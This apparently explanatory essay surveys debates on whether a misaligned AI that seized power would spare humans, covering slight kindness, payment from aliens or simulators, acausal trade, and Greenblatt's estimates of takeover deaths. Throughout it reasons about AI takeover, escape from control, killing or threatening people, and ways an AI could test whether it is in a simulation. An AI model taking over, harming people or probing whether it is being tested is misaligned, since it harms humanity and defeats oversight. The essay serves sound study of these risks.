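Another objection is that humans ask whether AIs will be kind because humans happen to be kind, and so treat an accident as if it were the natural result. On this view, Christiano is like a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. He agrees that this would be a good objection if the question were about art, since people ask whether an AI will love art only because they love it themselves. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether it will kill them, even a species with no kindness.

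Some people explain kindness to strangers as a misfire of care for babies and relatives. Others suggest that a genome holds too little information to specify more exact preferences. Christiano points out that people can easily tell relatives from strangers and the powerful from the weak, yet they still care a little about all of them. AI training also has flaws, and he has seen no persuasive argument that evolution's flaws would lead to kindness but the flaws in training wouldn't.

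The remaining objection is that one example proves little. Christiano thinks the argument that kindness is rare is itself a poorly grounded guess, and weaker evidence than even one observation. A simple calculation partly supports him. Suppose that, before looking at humans, you are 90% confident that only one mind in a million is kind and 10% confident that half are. If the first species you examine is kind, the probability of the second hypothesis rises to 99.998%.

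But human kindness is equally likely whether half of all minds are kind, or half of evolved minds and no AIs are, so the example isn't evidence for one over the other. To infer from it that AIs might be kind, Christiano has to assume that humans and AIs are similar in whatever makes a mind kind.

### Was human kindness an accident?

As Christiano describes Yudkowsky's view, perhaps 5% of alien species would be kind, but essentially no AI systems would be. On this view, human kindness depended on many particular facts about our ancestors. They needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship. The people near them were mostly allies. They understood others by empathy, and later they developed religions and came to believe in objective moral truths.

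Christiano counts about ten such factors and argues that their number counts against Yudkowsky's conclusion. If each had a 50% chance of occurring and kindness required all ten, only about 0.1% of species would be kind. If any one were enough to produce a little kindness, 99.9% would have some. Christiano thinks the factors add up, each making a species somewhat more or less kind. Another species would have a different mix, but extreme totals are rare when many small influences add up. To defend the conclusion, Yudkowsky would have to show that the factors work only in combination or that humans had unusually favourable ones, and Christiano has seen no argument for either.

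Christiano also lists similar pressures that could make an AI kind. Being kind to people is a good strategy during training, models learn to imitate humans who are known for their kindness, and people strongly expect models to appear kind. Yudkowsky expects these pressures to leave an AI with strange by-products instead of kindness, as evolution left humans with a taste for ice cream and an interest in condoms. Christiano answers that weaker pressures left humans with real kindness, even in conditions very unlike those they evolved in. He would accept a probability of about 50% that AI will be kind, or somewhat lower, but not one near zero.

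Christiano seems right that nobody has justified a near-zero estimate of the chance that an AI would care about humans even slightly. One commenter in the thread gives a 90% chance that the AIs humans are likely to build soon will have no kindness at all, arguing that a superintelligence must understand kindness but needn't value it. But the commenter calls this figure mostly "a made-up guess".

The evidence for kindness in AI isn't much better. When LessWrong users returned to the subject in 2024, some argued that a model trained on human writing would pick up some human niceness by default. Others replied that human writing covers the whole range of human conduct, and that people have often shown no kindness to those outside their own group. The question would also be hard to settle by experiment, because a model with a trace of kindness and a model that had only learned that people reward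 helpfulness would both help people whenever doing so required no sacrifice.

### Training that continues after the AI becomes intelligent

Christiano did find one of the arguments against him compelling. Humans evolved while they were stupid by a superintelligence's standards, and if evolution had kept shaping them as they became cleverer, they would eventually have stopped being so kind. A creature that can't calculate the consequences of every act may do best by being decent to its neighbours in general, but a cleverer one can work out when decency benefits it. Sincere concern for others then changes its behaviour only when decency doesn't benefit it, so evolution would tend to remove that concern. Unlike evolution in our case, AI developers keep training their systems after those systems become intelligent.

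Christiano thinks this argument only works if kindness is a real disadvantage during training. A model that people reward for being pleasant might lose nothing by being sincerely kind. But he agrees that an AI will stop being kind if developers train it for long enough on cases where kindness is a significant liability, as it might be for a system that learns to outbid rivals or win wars. So whether AI stays kind may depend partly on what companies use it for. After reading Christiano's argument, another commenter became more optimistic that aliens would be kind but stayed pessimistic about AI for roughly this reason.

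Selection might also continue after the AIs escape human control. A participant in the 2024 discussion imagined many AIs building successors and competing for resources. The ones best at seizing resources would multiply, and any slight concern for humans would fade over the generations. Humans could then expect mercy only if some early AIs cared about them slightly and the AIs learned to cooperate before too many generations had passed.

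Someone replied that an AI with slight concern for humans could foresee this and gain power first and be kind later, so selection would have nothing to act on. This seems right for a patient AI that can keep its values fixed. The same person accepted that the argument could fail in an all-out race. If competing AIs let the oceans boil before any of them had won, keeping people alive would take a lot of time and resources, and an AI that cared about humans by only one part in a million or a billion might not be willing to use that much.

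### Which kind of help?

Soares grants that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents "in precisely the right way", people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He mainly doubts that the AI would do it that way. He calls Christiano's notion of kindness "pseudokindness", because he thinks the word "kindness" has too many other associations.

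An AI might grant every wish, and perhaps only the most careful people would stay alive and well. It might instead satisfy the preferences people state, the ones their behaviour suggests, or the ones they would have if they were wiser and better informed. These can lead to very different lives. Soares asks whether a baby would ever grow up if the AI satisfied the baby's current preferences. An AI could take any of these approaches and truthfully claim to be satisfying human preferences, but he expects very few of them to turn out well for people.

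Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. If $5 could satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, he might pay it, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into beings who understand friendship. If people met a young alien civilisation, he guesses that they would teach it about friendship instead of granting its desires. An agent can therefore neglect a preference that takes very few resources to satisfy if it prefers another use of those resources. Similarly, Soares says that people who decided to preserve nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, which would leave nature very different. An AI that treated people this way might keep a "facsimile" of humanity, and he would count that as killing us.

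A reader of the exchange says they like chickens and would spend a large fraction of their resources to end factory farming, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens. This doesn't quite refute Christiano, because his definition concerns only agents that already exist, and someone can treat every living chicken well without caring whether there are any more. But if an AI felt that way about people, those now alive might live out their lives comfortably and be the last generation, unless the AI took their wish for children and grandchildren seriously.

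Christiano replies that helpers can ask the creatures what they want. If the creatures could communicate clearly and hated the plan, most people would try something else. He thinks only some utilitarians who hadn't yet reflected would go ahead with a plan that the creatures considered as bad as murder. Ordinary respect for autonomy is enough to avoid killing the creatures, without working out what they would want after ideal reflection. Another commenter adds that anyone afraid of ruining the creatures' lives can leave them alone.

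Soares answers that the creatures might endorse each change and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He compares them to teenagers with the power to commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy. This is a good reason to worry about what people would become under a slightly kind AI, but a much weaker reason to expect them all to die, because an AI that continues to seek people's agreement has to keep them alive.

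Soares wrote that the conversation was moving him somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep existing humans and "warp them in some direction it prefers". He thought the argument plausibly supported at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of this, and wasn't sure where he would end up. This moves his view from extinction towards survival in confinement, though that survival might not be worth much to the people who were warped. He also wrote that he hadn't really tried to quantify his confidence in his own prediction, that people would simply be dead, and didn't know whether it was above 90%.

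Both of them are guessing about what humans would do with powers no human has ever had. Christiano can show that an AI might leave people alive without winning this part of the argument, but he needs to win it to show that they would be glad it did.

### Would kindness survive reflection?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a different objection. He thinks it plausible, though unlikely, that an AI of roughly human ability would care about the preferences of existing beings. But he doesn't expect that concern to last once the AI has become far more powerful and revised its basic concepts. It might decide that "agent" and "preference" were confused ideas, or see no reason to favour existing minds over better ones that could exist.

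An AI that cares slightly about humans might direct that concern towards an idealised human instead of real people. Birds sometimes sit on a large painted egg instead of their own, and an AI might likewise prefer an exaggerated version of whatever it liked about people. Habryka suggests, very speculatively, that a language model's ideal human could be a mind optimised for producing internet text. The AI could fill its cities with such minds and believe it was being kind, even though the people it replaced were dead.

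Christiano took Habryka to be predicting that reflection makes minds impartial between existing and possible beings, as many utilitarians are. He doubted that humans, given time to think, would give up 99% of their kindness to those who already exist. Habryka replied that impartiality wasn't the point and compared the change to the loss of belief in gods. Someone from a pre-modern society might be shocked that later people do nothing for the gods in the sky, but those people haven't become harsh, they just no longer think "gods" describes anything real.

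The comparison with gods only partly supports Habryka. People exist and gods presumably don't, so an AI that revised its concepts would still find billions of beings who didn't want to die. Disbelief also hasn't brought spending on gods close to zero. People pay to maintain temples and statues of gods that nobody worships, and Habryka himself says he still finds the ancient gods "pretty cool" and likes the aesthetic. Even leftover fondness might be enough to motivate such a small amount of spending. But it might produce a museum of humanity with no living humans, which is closer to what Habryka fears.

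Another commenter argued that an AI with some kindness would refuse to change itself in ways that led to horrifying results. Habryka answered that the results would horrify him but not the AI, which would endorse each step. Ryan Greenblatt, another participant in the thread, expects that most humans or aliens would, on reflection, want to preserve existing beings who prefer to go on living. He adds that many would probably make binding commitments before they finished reflecting, so values that wouldn't survive that reflection could still have a lasting effect.

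A contributor to the 2024 discussion explained the disagreement by comparing cultures with friends. Someone who loves their country's culture, given the power to rewrite every detail of it, might change it so much that others who had loved it would find it abhorrent. Yet few people with the same power over their friends would remake them to suit their own taste. The contributor expects an AI to treat humanity like the culture, because human societies have long taught people how to care for one another, and no known training method gives an AI such detailed correction. That may be right, but it is a prediction about training and doesn't follow from anything about intelligence or reflection in general.

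### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject on the companion site for their 2025 book. On a page titled *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they answer, "Not in the way that matters."

Their most useful distinction is between an AI that has only some human values and one that has all of them but gives them little weight. Suppose one AI has all human values, accurately, but gives them only a billionth of its resources. People would get a very small share of the universe, and their future there would be good. Suppose another AI gives all its resources to its human values but lacks one of them, like Yudkowsky's mind without boredom. Someone could call either AI slightly or partly aligned, but only the first would give people a small good future. So the horizontal axis of the payoff curve combines at least two quantities, how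 accurate an AI's concern for people is and how much weight that concern carries.

Christiano's argument is about how much an AI would care about humans, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the hard part is getting it to care in the way humans would want. They doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from whatever ideas it met in training, which they suspect only humans do. Even if an AI did have "free people getting what they want" as one preference among millions or billions, they expect its other preferences to interfere. Humans who want to preserve nature might still want to get rid of larvae that eat other creatures alive, or at least anaesthetise the prey. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change them.

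The page lists several ways in which slight concern for people could go wrong:

- The AI grants any wish, and someone wishes for humanity's destruction.
- It satisfies people's desire for revenge as readily as their desire for love.
- It governs for ever by the values of the 2020s.
- It steers human development to suit its own odd tastes.
- It counts all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous ones.
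- It copies everyone's brain into a simulated world, where the first to master the environment become permanent dictators.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these cases as illustrations, not predictions. The cases support the claim that slight concern could lead to a bad future much better than the claim that it would leave nobody alive. People survive in several of them, and permanent rule by the values of the 2020s, though it might become frustrating, would be far better for most people than extinction.

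Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for human extinction relies mainly on the separate claim that AIs won't care about humans even this much. *Resources for Chapter 5* pairs this with another central claim, that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. The efficiency claim is a good reason to doubt that an indifferent AI would keep people as workers or trading partners. It doesn't apply to an AI that wants people to exist for their own sake, because nothing else could replace them. Whether humans survive then depends on whether the AI has such a preference, and both sides can do little more than guess about that.

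Yudkowsky and Soares aren't certain that AI would kill everyone, but they consider it "overwhelmingly more likely." In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to a warning shouted to a friend who is about to drink poison. The friend might survive through a medical miracle, but nobody would mention that in the warning.

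In his earlier post, Soares argues that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it reflects and becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Reducing humanity's share from a half to a trillionth doesn't make it easier to specify what the AI should do with that share, or to make the goal stick. If he is right, a modest improvement in alignment would not be enough to save everyone's life.

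One of Christiano's readers instead wants developers to aim for this sort of kindness explicitly, as a fallback if they fail at everything else, because human survival requires so little of an AI. Another participant in the thread suggests, as a very simple first approximation, that the AI set aside some resources for people and then leave them alone. That looks easier to specify than everything humans value, since people would work out for themselves what a good life is. But it doesn't help developers make an AI reliably hold this goal, and nobody has shown how to do that for any goal.

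### Preferences that point the other way

A trace of kindness can save people only if the AI has no stronger reason to harm them. One reader asks why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of some uglier human trait, such as enjoying its enemies' suffering or arbitrary power over others. The argument from messy preferences supports these traits as well as kindness, so it can't be enough by itself. Christiano agrees that an AI might have preferences about humans that conflict with our own. But he thinks spite is much less likely to develop in AI than it was in humans, because it is hard to see what a model would gain from it during training. So his hope depends more on what training rewards than on how many preferences an AI has.

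Our treatment of animals raises a similar problem. A participant in the 2024 discussion accepts that humanity may spend more than a millionth of its resources on protecting animals, but points out that it spends far more on producing meat, cheese and eggs, against the animals' preferences. Humans can therefore pass Christiano's test and still treat cows badly. People might be in less danger of being farmed, since if the claim that humans aren't an efficient solution to anything is right, a superintelligence could presumably make anything it needed without them.

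Christiano thinks that AIs' strategic reasons for sparing humanity matter more to our survival than whether they care about people for their own sake, to the extent that the two can be separated. AIs with no kindness might spare people as part of a bargain. Slightly kind AIs might still kill people in a war among themselves, or because human survival stood in the way of something they wanted.

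## An AI that is paid to spare humanity

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if someone else rewarded it for doing so. Humans couldn't offer the reward after a takeover, because the AI could already take everything they owned. It would have to come from aliens, from whoever was running the world as a simulation, or from a distant civilisation that the AI would never meet. Greenblatt, in his Redwood Research notes on AI takeover, lists all three as possible reasons for an AI to have a small motive to keep humans alive. Sparing humanity would probably use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could reach, so even an unlikely reward might be enough.

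### Aliens who might buy humans

Suppose an AI takes over, spreads through space and meets an alien civilisation with territory of its own. Some aliens might want humans to exist and offer the AI matter or energy in exchange for them. A paperclip maximiser would accept this trade if it ended up with more paperclips.

Soares accepts this possibility, although he is the main critic of the idea that bargaining will save humanity. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), he suggests that an AI might scan people's brains before killing them and keep the scans in case a buyer turned up. Friendly aliens might then revive the people and give them a little space to live in. A reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want a human zoo, and suggested that there may be many kinds of aliens, only some of which need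 to care.

But the AI would preserve only what it expected buyers to pay for. If the nearest expanding aliens are 100 million light years away, and they and the AI set out at the same time at almost the speed of light, they will meet in about 50 million years. Storing brain scans for that long would presumably take far fewer resources than keeping Earth habitable. Unless the aliens would pay extra for people whom the AI had never killed, this kind of trade leads to people being killed and later revived as copies, which some people wouldn't count as survival.

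A reader of Greenblatt's notes argues that the buyers would also have to be sad about the absence of humans in particular, so that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it. The reader gives all forms of trade with aliens a combined 5–10% chance of making an AI care about keeping humans.

### Rewards from outside a simulation

The AI might also worry that its world is a simulation, a computer model so detailed that a mind inside it can't tell it from reality. The idea of using this worry to protect humanity goes back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, turns it into a concrete proposal.

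Suppose humanity solves alignment, comes to control a large part of the universe, and uses a small share of its resources to simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. In some of these simulations a misaligned AI takes over, and the simulators watch what it does next.

To earn a reward, the AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave people alone. It must also change its own code so that it will never harm them and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is real. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a server to run on.

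An AI that has really taken over can't be sure that it isn't simulated. By complying, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it isn't. It can still conquer the rest of the universe. As it expands, it will become more confident that its world is real, since nobody is likely to simulate so much space, but by then it will have made its commitment to humanity binding.

Soares had argued that an AI would be able to tell the real world from a simulation. It could test whether its world had enough computing power to solve problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring enormous numbers. It could also make superintelligent trades on the stock market, because the market's response might be impossible to fake without simulating a great many human brains. Matolcsi agrees that nobody could fool an AI with today's technology, but argues that a civilisation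 with the resources of whole galaxies could do much better, and that an AI inside the simulation wouldn't know what computers, or even what laws of physics, existed outside. The terms of the deal also forbid the AI to run such tests before committing itself.

Soares also doubts whether the simulators would reward mercy at all. They might instead reward an AI for being good at pursuing its own goals, or for making corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that the descendants of humans would have at least as good a reason as anyone else to simulate this moment in Earth's history, so an AI would probably think of them first.

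### When is the reward large enough?

Suppose that to spare humanity, the AI must give up 10⁻⁹ of a universe, meaning a billionth of everything one civilisation could reach. The AI thinks there is a 1% chance that it is in a simulation whose makers would give it 10⁻⁶ of a universe for sparing humanity. Its expected reward is 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸ of a universe, ten times what it gives up, so it spares humanity. It would do the same for any chance above about 0.1%.

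The numbers are invented, and the answer changes quickly with them.

| Change to the example | Expected reward for sparing | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁸ | Spares humanity |
| A 50% chance that the makers would break their promise | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | Spares humanity |
| The chance of being in such a simulation is one in a million | 10⁻¹² | Kills, since the cost is 1,000 times the reward |
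| A further 2% chance of being in a simulation whose makers would pay 10⁻⁶ for killing | 10⁻⁸, against 2 × 10⁻⁸ for killing | Kills |
| The AI ignores such arguments | Treated as 0 | Kills |

People might well break the promise. They would want the bargain now, while they fear dying, but if alignment succeeded they would be safe and might prefer to keep their planets. A commenter compares the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi answers that he is asking for only about one part in a hundred million, and that a rich adult might honour a vow that small.

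An AI could accept many rival bids and still spare humanity. Soares asks why simulators would pay for humans "rather than giant gold obelisks", but an AI could build an obelisk out of an asteroid, spare humanity, and hope to collect both rewards. Only bids that require harming people or using up Earth compete directly. A commenter suggests that the AI itself could make such a bid by running simulations after it wins and rewarding younger copies of itself for ignoring humans. Matolcsi doubts that it would outbid people, because an AI that values all planets equally would offer at most one planet for Earth, whereas many humans would give up several to save everyone they know.

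Ten planets may still be too little to make up for the delay to the AI's expansion. Matolcsi accepts this and says that the simulators should offer more than the AI expects to lose. He estimates that the AI would lose at most a hundred-millionth (10⁻⁸) of the reachable universe by waiting a year, allowing for aliens who might claim territory first. The expected reward in the example is the same size, so the AI would have almost nothing to gain by sparing anyone.

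The problem in the last row of the table differs from the others because the simulators can't fix it by offering a larger reward. If there is only a 10% chance that an AI would take reasoning about simulations seriously, the bargain can raise humanity's chance of survival by at most ten percentage points. Matolcsi guesses that an AI that dismisses hypothetical arguments would struggle to carry out a takeover, but he admits that some very politically shrewd people would never act on an argument about simulations.

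Some AIs would be easier to persuade than a paperclip maximiser. An AI that mainly wants to go on existing would gain little from one more planet, but it would be a disaster for it if simulators switched it off. Matolcsi thinks simulators could guarantee such an AI's survival in return for its handing power to an aligned successor.

### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is trade between agents that can't communicate or affect each other. Each does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do its part. Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle, shows why anyone might act this way. You can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

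Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking one, whatever is already inside. But people who take one box are more likely to find the million, so they do better on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Decision theories based only on what a choice causes recommend taking both boxes. The "logical" decision theories that Soares favours recommend taking one, because the predictor's earlier action depended on how you would choose.

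The predictor could also be a civilisation that has solved alignment, in a part of reality the AI can never observe. This civilisation makes paperclips if it predicts that a paperclip-maximising AI elsewhere would spare the people who built it, so more paperclips will exist if the AI is the kind that spares people. Matolcsi regards his simulations as basically a concrete version of this trade. The simulation argument relies on weaker assumptions about the AI, though, because an AI that considers only what its actions cause could still want the ten planets. In pure acausal trade, the AI has to be willing to spare people even when it is certain its world is real.

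For an AI that counts every paperclip in existence equally, it makes no difference how many simulations people run. Suppose that a fraction q of civilisations solve alignment, that each of these spends a share f of its universe on rewards, and that an AI in any other civilisation gives up a share c to spare its makers. A general policy of sparing then pays if

qf > (1 − q)c.

Dividing the reward among a million simulations makes the AI more likely to be in one of them, but each share is a million times smaller. With f = 10⁻⁶ and c = 10⁻⁹, as in the earlier example, q has to be above about 0.1%. Matolcsi accepts that the number of simulations doesn't matter to such an AI, but he would still run many, in case the first AI to take over reasons less consistently.

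*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that even if acausal reasoning is the best way to maximise expected utility, agents that use it won't necessarily gain more resources than other agents. Training might therefore never favour acausal reasoning.

Soares stresses that even an AI that reasoned this way would cooperate only when its partner's behaviour depended on its own, and would exploit anyone who cooperated regardless. Suppose some people have an AI locked up and release it because they see a 50% chance that it will keep a promise to give them half the universe. An AI that planned to break the promise would look the same to them, so they would release it too, and it would keep the whole universe. The bargain would work only if they understood the AI well enough to tell whether it would keep its word, and Soares thinks people who could do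 that could probably build an aligned AI instead. Humanity today can't make such predictions, though a civilisation with its own aligned superintelligence might be able to.

In a looser version, called "evidential cooperation in large worlds", an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents do elsewhere, so no one has to predict a particular partner. If the agent gives a little weight to what others value, it can expect agents like it to give some weight to its own values. Christiano thinks this would be enough to make an AI care a "tiny, tiny bit" about anything that matters a lot to any evolved civilisation. Soares says the idea has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely. Neither gives a full argument in that exchange.

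### Who can afford to pay?

All the human offers depend on some version of humanity solving alignment, because the payment has to come from resources that people control without the AI's permission. People can't promise to reward the AI out of whatever it leaves them. Soares gives the example of an AI that could either keep the whole universe or give humans half and get back 1% of a universe as a reward. It would refuse, because it would end up with 0.51 of a universe instead of 1.

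Such places might exist if the universe is large enough to contain many civilisations like ours, or if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. On that interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so humanity might succeed in another branch even if it fails in this one.

Soares warns that a 20% chance of success doesn't mean 20% of branches succeed. If you know a coin has either two heads or two tails, you might put the chance of heads at 50%, but the coin will land the same way in nearly every branch. Alignment may likewise have been too hard for the people who attempted it. If success took 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² would succeed, and its survivors couldn't buy one star for each failed branch even if they spent everything they had.

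Matolcsi replies that we need not count only branches that separated from ours recently. A civilisation that diverged 200 years ago would contain different people, but some of them might have the same idea and carry it out. Soares agrees that going back even 50 years could improve the odds enormously, because small accidents change who is born. But he objects that more distant relatives would care less about us and would have many more failed civilisations to help. Matolcsi answers that there would also be more successful civilisations to share the work. The inequality supports him, since it includes only the proportion of civilisations that succeed, but it holds only if the successful ones are willing to spend resources on strangers.

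The two of them later tried to settle part of the dispute with a bet, but Soares conceded before they had agreed on the terms. He withdrew his argument that simulators couldn't aim their offers accurately enough at real AIs. He also accepted that a meaningful share of aliens might help humanity under an agreement that works like insurance, in which civilisations that solve alignment use some of their resources to rescue those that don't. But he still expects any rescuers to act mostly on their own wishes, so that any future humanity got would be "weird rather than nice".

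The bargain wouldn't make the universe as a whole much better. When a successful civilisation gives an AI ten planets to save one Earth, it loses ten planets it could have filled with good lives. Matolcsi admits that this is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, and supports it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. The bargain would add a low, flat step to the payoff curve, because people might survive under an AI with no concern for them, and making that AI slightly kinder would change little. Their survival would depend on how often other civilisations got alignment right.

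### The same mechanism can carry threats

If distant rewards can influence an AI, distant punishments can too. Soares considers a plan in which humans who survived elsewhere would run many copies of an AI and make them suffer if it refused to hand over part of the universe. He expects the AI to ignore this, because an agent that gives in to threats invites more of them. Matolcsi rejects such plans mainly on moral grounds. He wants every simulated AI to end up glad it existed, so even one that refuses to cooperate may get a server to run on.

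An AI could also threaten people. If it would kill humans for their atoms, a payment to spare them compensates it for the atoms it gives up. But if it knows that some distant civilisation would pay to protect humans, it might threaten to torture them, which it would otherwise have no reason to do. Greenblatt thinks it unlikely that anyone would want to harm such a powerless group. He notes, however, that an AI might do so to carry out a threat or because someone else had paid it to, and that the results would probably be worse than death.

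Distant rewards could also help bring about a takeover. *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (2026), from Redwood Research, considers AIs that mainly want high reward. A hostile country could promise to reward such an AI later for helping to disempower its developers, and a misaligned AI that had taken over could reward the AIs that had helped it. The essay calls it "worryingly likely" that reward-seeking AIs would respond. So an AI that was easy to persuade to spare humanity might also be easy to persuade to help with a takeover.

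Some of Matolcsi's readers therefore urged him not to commit to the scheme in advance, but only to promise to think it through once humanity was safe. He agreed that an unconditional promise would be unwise while nobody knows how to deal with blackmail of this kind. But he feared that his future self, no longer in danger, would think carefully and decide to keep the planets, so he proposed a promise that would hold unless serious new drawbacks emerged.

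## Greenblatt's estimate of deaths in an AI takeover

An AI that had taken over might spare humanity because it cared slightly about people or because it expected someone to give it something in return. In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt tries to estimate the expected number of deaths given those possibilities. He guesses that, on average across the possible outcomes, about half the people alive at the time would die, and that there is about a 25% chance that nobody would survive.

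All the probabilities in Greenblatt's estimate and the rival estimates are personal judgements, because nobody has data on AI takeovers. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. But he divides the estimate into steps, so a reader who disagrees with one can adjust it and see how much the total changes.

### Takeover, death and extinction

Greenblatt uses "takeover" in the usual sense, to mean misaligned AIs gaining effectively all power. He excludes cases where another human group controls the AIs, where the AIs gain power through deals with humans that the AIs largely honor, or where digital minds descended from humans hold an appreciable share of the power.

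Greenblatt also counts it as death to change people without their informed consent, if they would consider the change as bad as death or if it makes them extremely different people. An AI that rewired everyone's brain to approve of it would have killed everyone in this sense. So Soares's scenario, in which an AI keeps existing humans alive but warps them, could count as extinction.

Greenblatt uses "extinction" to mean that every human is dead, in this broad sense, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. It doesn't count if people make an informed choice to end humanity. People living in shelters on a ruined planet would count as survivors, although Greenblatt notes that some fates he doesn't count as death could be just as bad or worse.

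### The steps of the estimate

Greenblatt starts with industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone unless the AIs had at least a small motive to prevent it. He puts the chance that they have such a motive at about 85%, and the chance that a small motive fails to protect people at about 20%. The chance that people are protected from industrial expansion is therefore 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, which he rounds to 70%.

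He then lowers the 20% chance of failure to 15%, because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on keeping people alive, which would overcome most of the reasons for failure. This raises the protected share to 72%. He also allows for the possibility that some AIs might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He estimates that expansion would kill about 30% of people on average.

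| Cause of death | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Not given, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The second row is low because Greenblatt doubts that an AI would keep such a specific wish after reflection. An AI might develop odd preferences about humans because humans appear throughout its training data, but he expects it to end up caring about something more general than the people who are alive. The figures in the last row assume that expansion doesn't cause extinction.

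The right-hand column adds up to 24%, or roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt estimates that 35% of people die from all causes together. The expected share of people who die is therefore

25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%,

which he rounds to 50%.

Greenblatt doesn't show how he got the 35%, but his other figures imply a similar number. When expansion doesn't kill everyone, it kills about 16% of people on average. The corresponding figures are about 21% for the takeover itself and 4% for hostile wishes, if "many fatalities" there means nearly everyone. If the three causes are independent, together they kill about 37%.

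The AIs' expansion after a takeover is three times as likely as the takeover itself to cause extinction, but the two kill similar numbers of people on average. Both therefore matter for preventing deaths, though expansion is the greater worry for someone concerned only with extinction.

### Why a small motive might not save people

Greenblatt gives three main reasons why an AI with a small motive to spare people might still let its industry kill them: it might be impatient, be racing other AIs, or never get around to such a small priority.

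Greenblatt thinks impatience is less dangerous than it first appears, because an impatient AI is less likely to take over at all. Much of what it wants may have lost its value by the time a takeover is complete, and it has more reason to accept a deal that humans offer now. A race between AIs is dangerous only if protecting people would substantially reduce any one AI's eventual share. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would understand that it cared slightly about people and still neglect them.

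A reader of Greenblatt's notes thinks a small motive to spare people usually won't be enough. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. An AI that slightly liked the idea of a living Earth might likewise choose an extra galaxy over Earth every time. Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI will give up a billionth of its resources for people however much it could otherwise do with them. He expects this kind partly because humans have it. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The reader answers that this describes humans well but is a poor fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning.

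This disagreement affects the 85% more than the 20%. An AI that always prefers the galaxy lacks the kind of motive Greenblatt is counting, so anyone who agrees with the critic should lower the 85%.

A small motive to keep people alive does even less to protect them when killing them would help an AI take over. Suppose an AI would give up a millionth of everything to keep people alive, but killing most of them would raise its chance of a successful takeover from 99% to 99.9%. Killing them would gain it 0.9% of everything on average, 9,000 times what it would give up to keep them alive. Greenblatt therefore thinks only a large motive would do much to prevent deaths in the takeover itself.

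How useful killing would be depends on how strong the AI is. A weak AI might need to kill many people to be confident of winning, and failed takeover attempts by other AIs could kill many more. But mass killing could also provoke a stronger response or drive away the AI's human allies. Greenblatt was moderately persuaded by the argument that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Several readers object that coup leaders want a population to rule or goods to sell abroad, and an AI might want neither. This objection seems strongest once robots can do the work that keeps the AI running. Before that, the AI would need people to operate power stations and factories.

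Christiano ranks the causes differently in his comments on Soares's 2023 post about why an AI would kill us. He puts war between powerful AIs first, and also lists weak AIs that kill people while taking over and AIs whose preferences conflict with human survival, such as wanting Earth in particular for a data centre. He thinks all of these are more likely than an AI that cares nothing for people and kills them for their resources. He and Greenblatt differ partly because they categorize deaths differently. Greenblatt counts deaths from an industrial race between AIs as deaths from expansion.

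### Changing the chance of a small motive

The total is most sensitive to the 85%. To see how it moves, assume that expansion kills everyone if the AI has no motive to spare people, and never kills everyone if it has one. This reproduces Greenblatt's 15% chance of extinction from expansion. If his other figures stay the same, and p is the chance of at least a small motive, the expected share of people who survive is

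p × 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.65 ≈ 0.59p.

0.96 is the chance that humanity avoids extinction from the AI's hostile wishes, 0.95 is the chance that it avoids extinction from the takeover, and 0.65 is the share of people who survive if humanity isn't wiped out.

| Chance of at least a small motive | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 41% |
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 22% | 50% |
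| 50% | 54% | 70% |
| 35% | 68% | 79% |
| 12.5% | 89% | 93% |

Even if every AI had a small motive to spare humanity, about 40% of people would die in a takeover. Each drop of ten percentage points in the chance that an AI has this motive adds about six percentage points to the expected share of people who die.

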